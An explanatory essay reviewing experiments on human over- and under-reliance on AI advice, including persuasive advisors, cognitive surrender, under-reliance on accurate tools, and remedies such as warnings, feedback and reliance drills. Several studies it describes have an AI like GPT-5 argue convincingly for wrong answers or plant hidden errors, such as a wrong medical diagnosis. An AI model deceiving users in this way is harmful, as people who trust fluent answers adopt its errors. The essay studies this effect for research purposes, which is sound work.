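(Experiment 3 also tested one-line hints, which the table leaves out.)

With feedback, people relied less on an advisor that had misled them, but the drop was smaller than one might expect. In the first experiment, 61% of people still changed their minds on its advice after it had given four wrong answers in a row. Given how unsure they were, about 40% would have switched by chance.

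Without feedback, the advisor's record made no detectable difference. In the second experiment, an advisor that had been wrong all four times persuaded 89% of people, and one that had been right every time persuaded 90%. In the third, the advisor with the bad record persuaded more people, 48% to 38%, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Feedback also made people easier to mislead. In the third experiment, an advisor with a good record talked 67% of people out of a right answer if they knew about the record, but only 38% if they didn't. A dishonest advisor like the letting agency's translator could exploit this by building a good record first.

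In the fourth experiment, people had high trust in the AI before it had proved itself. GPT-5 won 83% of its disagreements on the first question, while human advisors won 50%. Trust in the AI therefore had little room to rise and more room to fall, but lowering it took feedback about the AI's mistakes.

A good record barely helped the human advisors, perhaps because they explained correct answers poorly. They made false statements in 35% of the conversations where they argued for the truth, compared with about 5% for GPT-5.

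### What people noticed without feedback

People could partly detect the advisor's errors. On the first question in experiments 1 and 2, before the advisor had any track record, they held out against it in 43% of disagreements when it was wrong but only 16% when it was right, so their resistance was some evidence of an error.

The advantage of true claims over false ones seems to depend on how sure people were of their own answers. They were very confident about the early questions. Pooling all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated the advantage at about 17 percentage points when people were 90% sure of their own answer, but only about one point when they were 50% sure. The advantage also disappeared when there was no conversation and the advisor only displayed a line naming an answer as correct, with no argument. People were then no better at resisting false claims than true ones.

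The tenant might resist a false claim about the rent they agreed to, but clause 14 is like the fifth question in the second experiment. Feeling sure isn't a safe guide either. The questions were tricky, and 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

People also didn't apply what they noticed on the early questions to the last one. In the second experiment, they rejected many of the bad advisor's early claims but still believed it on the fifth question. Perhaps they were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the advisor was unreliable.

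Even when people concluded that the advisor was unreliable, they didn't always act on it. In the first experiment, those with the bad advisor rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet most still took its final advice. So a survey that asks users whether they trust an AI may be a poor guide to how much they rely on it.

People also could not tell why the advisor was wrong. On average, they rated honest errors and deliberate instructions to mislead as about equally likely for the bad advisor, at 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7. A tenant who caught the letting agency's translator in a mistake might therefore blame its poor German and keep using it.

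The results without feedback come from students at one American university, who answered two-option questions with no money at stake and talked to a model that OpenAI has since withdrawn. The model also tried to persuade them, whereas an ordinary chatbot usually argues less hard for its mistakes and may not disagree with the user at all. The 89% therefore doesn't estimate how often people believe a chatbot's errors in daily life. The comparison between 89% and 90% is more informative, because everyone faced the same kind of persuasion and only the record differed.

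### Giving up "I don't know"

A tenant who can't read clause 14 can leave the question open, but access to an AI seems to make people much less likely to do that. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. Some could ask an AI model that got nearly all of them wrong.

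In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without the AI and 6% of the time with it. In a repeat that used recorded wrong answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. When no money was at stake, people answered 27.5% of questions correctly without the AI and 9.2% with it, so some people must have given up right answers for wrong ones. Confidence, which was measured in one experiment, rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

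Financial incentives helped a little. In three of the experiments, some participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. When the researchers reminded them of this before every question, people with the AI declined 8% of the time instead of 2%, and their accuracy rose from 11% to 16%. Based on these figures, they still lost about six cents per question on average, while people without the AI lost about half a cent.

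Participants didn't know the tool was unreliable, so its unreliability doesn't rule out that they were delegating sensibly, as the researchers argue it does. Someone who has found chatbots good at trivia might reasonably expect this one to know about films, and newer models did get most of these questions right at least some of the time. Marcoccia and colleagues also leave open whether people would stop saying "I don't know" as readily with an AI that was usually right. The experiments still show that an answer's availability has little to do with its quality but can greatly change what people think they know.

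People also accept wrong answers that they could check. Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people problems with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. (The ball costs five cents.)

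Shaw and Nave let participants consult a version of ChatGPT secretly set to give the right answer on some problems and a tempting wrong one on others. According to Marcoccia and colleagues, people who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident. Neither time pressure nor payment for right answers removed the effect. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer as their own with hardly any thought. They add that deferring can be sensible when the system is better than the user.

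### When people rely on an AI too little

In other experiments, people ignored good advice. He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, asked 234 people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Participants first decided alone, then saw the AI's verdict and the words that had most influenced it, and could change their answers. The AI was right on eight reviews out of ten. Participants guessed that it was right on about six, and switched to its answer in only 31% of disagreements. Their final answers were 64% accurate, but they would have been 80% accurate if they had always followed the AI.

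Blanchard and colleagues describe another case, in which members of the public used leading models to identify a medical condition and decide what to do about it. These people did worse than the models did alone, and no better than people who used their usual sources.

It isn't clear why people rely too much on the AI in some experiments and too little in others. One likely reason is that most people feel able to judge a hotel review, but few have a view about the colour of a cartoon turtle. The form of the advice probably matters too. In He's study, participants saw a verdict and some highlighted words, while Jones's participants talked with a fluent advisor that could answer their objections. In Jones's third experiment, conversations changed 42% of people's answers, compared with 17% for one-line hints. A tenant who asks a chatbot about German law has no view of their own and gets a fluent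 reply, so relying on it too much seems the greater danger.

People can also respond too weakly to the difference between a good AI and a bad one. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and get one, three or five wrong. They then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. The best bids would have been about 45, 35 and 25 cents if the tool kept succeeding at the same rate, but the average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents.

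Some of the caution was reasonable, because people had to write the instructions for the new diagrams themselves and may have doubted their own skill. But their bids fell by only six cents while the expected reward fell by twenty. The researchers had also expected mistakes on simple diagrams to discourage people more than mistakes on complex ones, since a tool that fails at easy things is hard to predict, but the average bids of 23 and 25 cents did not differ significantly.

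### Better discrimination or just less reliance

A remedy for over-reliance can make people reject more wrong answers simply by making them reject more answers of every kind. Suppose an advisor gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones. The following invented figures compare a general warning with a remedy that helps people tell the two apart:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
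|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 76 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 19% |
| More suspicion of everything | 60 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 19% |
| Better discrimination | 72 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 12% |

The suspicious user avoids four wrong answers but gives up sixteen right ones, and the answers they accept are no more reliable than before. An experiment in which the AI is always wrong can't distinguish these remedies, because anything that lowers reliance looks like an improvement. For example, the ten-cent stakes may have made people better at spotting wrong answers about films, or only more reluctant to use the AI.

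General warnings do little even to lower people's reliance on an AI. The students in Skitka's experiment relied on their aid despite knowing it could be wrong, and Jones's participants relied on their advisor despite having read that it might not always be correct and that they should think critically. Blanchard and colleagues report that the usual notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Specific warnings look more promising. In a study covering three kinds of task, descriptions of where an AI tended to fail helped people find its errors and rely on it more appropriately. A note that the translator often mistranslates *grundsätzlich* would give the tenant a word to search for.

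Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This doesn't prove that the training made people better at telling good instructions from bad, because someone who ignored every instruction would make no commission errors. Working in pairs didn't reduce either kind of error, so having a friend read the translation too may not protect the tenant much.

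People who write down their own answer before seeing an AI's advice can't later persuade themselves that they agreed with it all along, but they may still rely on it too much or too little. All of Jones's participants answered first, and up to 95% of them still switched. He's participants also answered first, and they switched too seldom. Neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the advice straight away, so neither measures the effect of answering first.

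**Forced reflection.** Designers can also add features that make people think before they accept an answer, which *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) calls "cognitive forcing functions". According to research summarised in *Is That Clear?* (2026), these features can reduce over-reliance, although people like them less. The paper also cites evidence that questions designed to make people reason about an AI's answer can improve discrimination by helping them spot flawed claims. However, reflection can only draw on what a person already knows, so it would not enable the tenant, who knows no German, to check clause 14.

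A study by He and colleagues tested whether debugging exercises would help people judge an AI better. Participants worked through eight more reviews, marked whether the AI was right, corrected the words it had highlighted and then saw what they had missed. Afterwards, their accuracy fell from 67% to 63%.

This may be because participants showed no sign of being able to tell when the AI was right, either before or after the exercise. When they had started with the wrong answer and the AI had the right one, they switched to its answer 38% of the time before the exercise and 30% afterwards. When they had started with the right answer and the AI was wrong, they switched 36% of the time before and 39% afterwards. These figures are rough, since each set of ten reviews contained only two wrong verdicts. The exercise may also have misled participants about how often the AI was wrong, because it was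 wrong on half of the practice reviews and only a fifth of the others.

**Reliance drills.** A company can test its staff by secretly planting mistakes in an AI's answers, much as some companies send their employees fake scam emails. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes this for settings such as hospitals. In its example, a model that normally links a particular heart sound to the right disorder gets a hidden instruction to name the wrong disorder and explain it convincingly. A medical student who reports the mistake passes the drill. Whoever runs the drill must stop the student before a patient is harmed, and explain the drill afterwards.

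The proposal includes no results from real drills. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that people might overcorrect and start rejecting good advice. A drill that contains only planted errors would reward this, because someone who rejects everything would get a perfect score. To measure how well people tell good advice from bad, the drill would also have to count how many unaltered, correct answers they reject.

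### When nobody knows the right answers

Outcome feedback has some of the best evidence behind it. It lowered reliance on Jones's bad advisor and can also raise reliance on a good one. In *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021), about 1,500 people predicted whether couples who met at speed-dating events would want a second date. People who learned the outcome after each couple moved further towards the AI's predictions, which were better than their own on average. Explanations of the AI's predictions had a smaller and less reliable effect. But feedback improved people's own predictions only modestly.

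Feedback, debugging exercises like He's and payments for accuracy all require someone to know the right answers. So does describing where an AI tends to fail. These remedies can still use similar questions with known answers, such as the clauses of the sample lease. But they help only if people apply what they learn to the questions they can't check, which Jones's participants didn't do on their own.

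Reliance drills also need known answers, at least as Hunter and colleagues define them. They call a person over-reliant for following AI advice on a problem that person would have solved better alone. By that definition, a tenant who reads no German can hardly be over-reliant on an AI translator, no matter how many of its errors they accept.

A friend could still run a more limited drill by secretly changing a few figures in the English translation and seeing whether the tenant notices that they no longer match the German page. The friend wouldn't need to know any German. But the drill would test how carefully the tenant compares the two texts, not whether the translation was right to begin with. If the translator had wrongly written "30" where the German has "90", and the friend changed it to "90", the change would correct the translation instead of adding an error.

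Declining to answer, like general warnings, answering first and forced reflection, doesn't require anyone to know the correct answer. Before opening the app, the tenant could write down that they don't know the notice period and what they would do if they couldn't find out. Nobody seems to have tested whether this keeps people from being misled by a fluent answer, but it would at least record what the tenant knew before seeing one.

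No one could test a remedy on questions whose answers nobody knows. If it makes people reject 30% of an advisor's answers instead of 10%, the additional rejected answers could be mostly wrong or mostly right, and the rejection rate would be the same either way.
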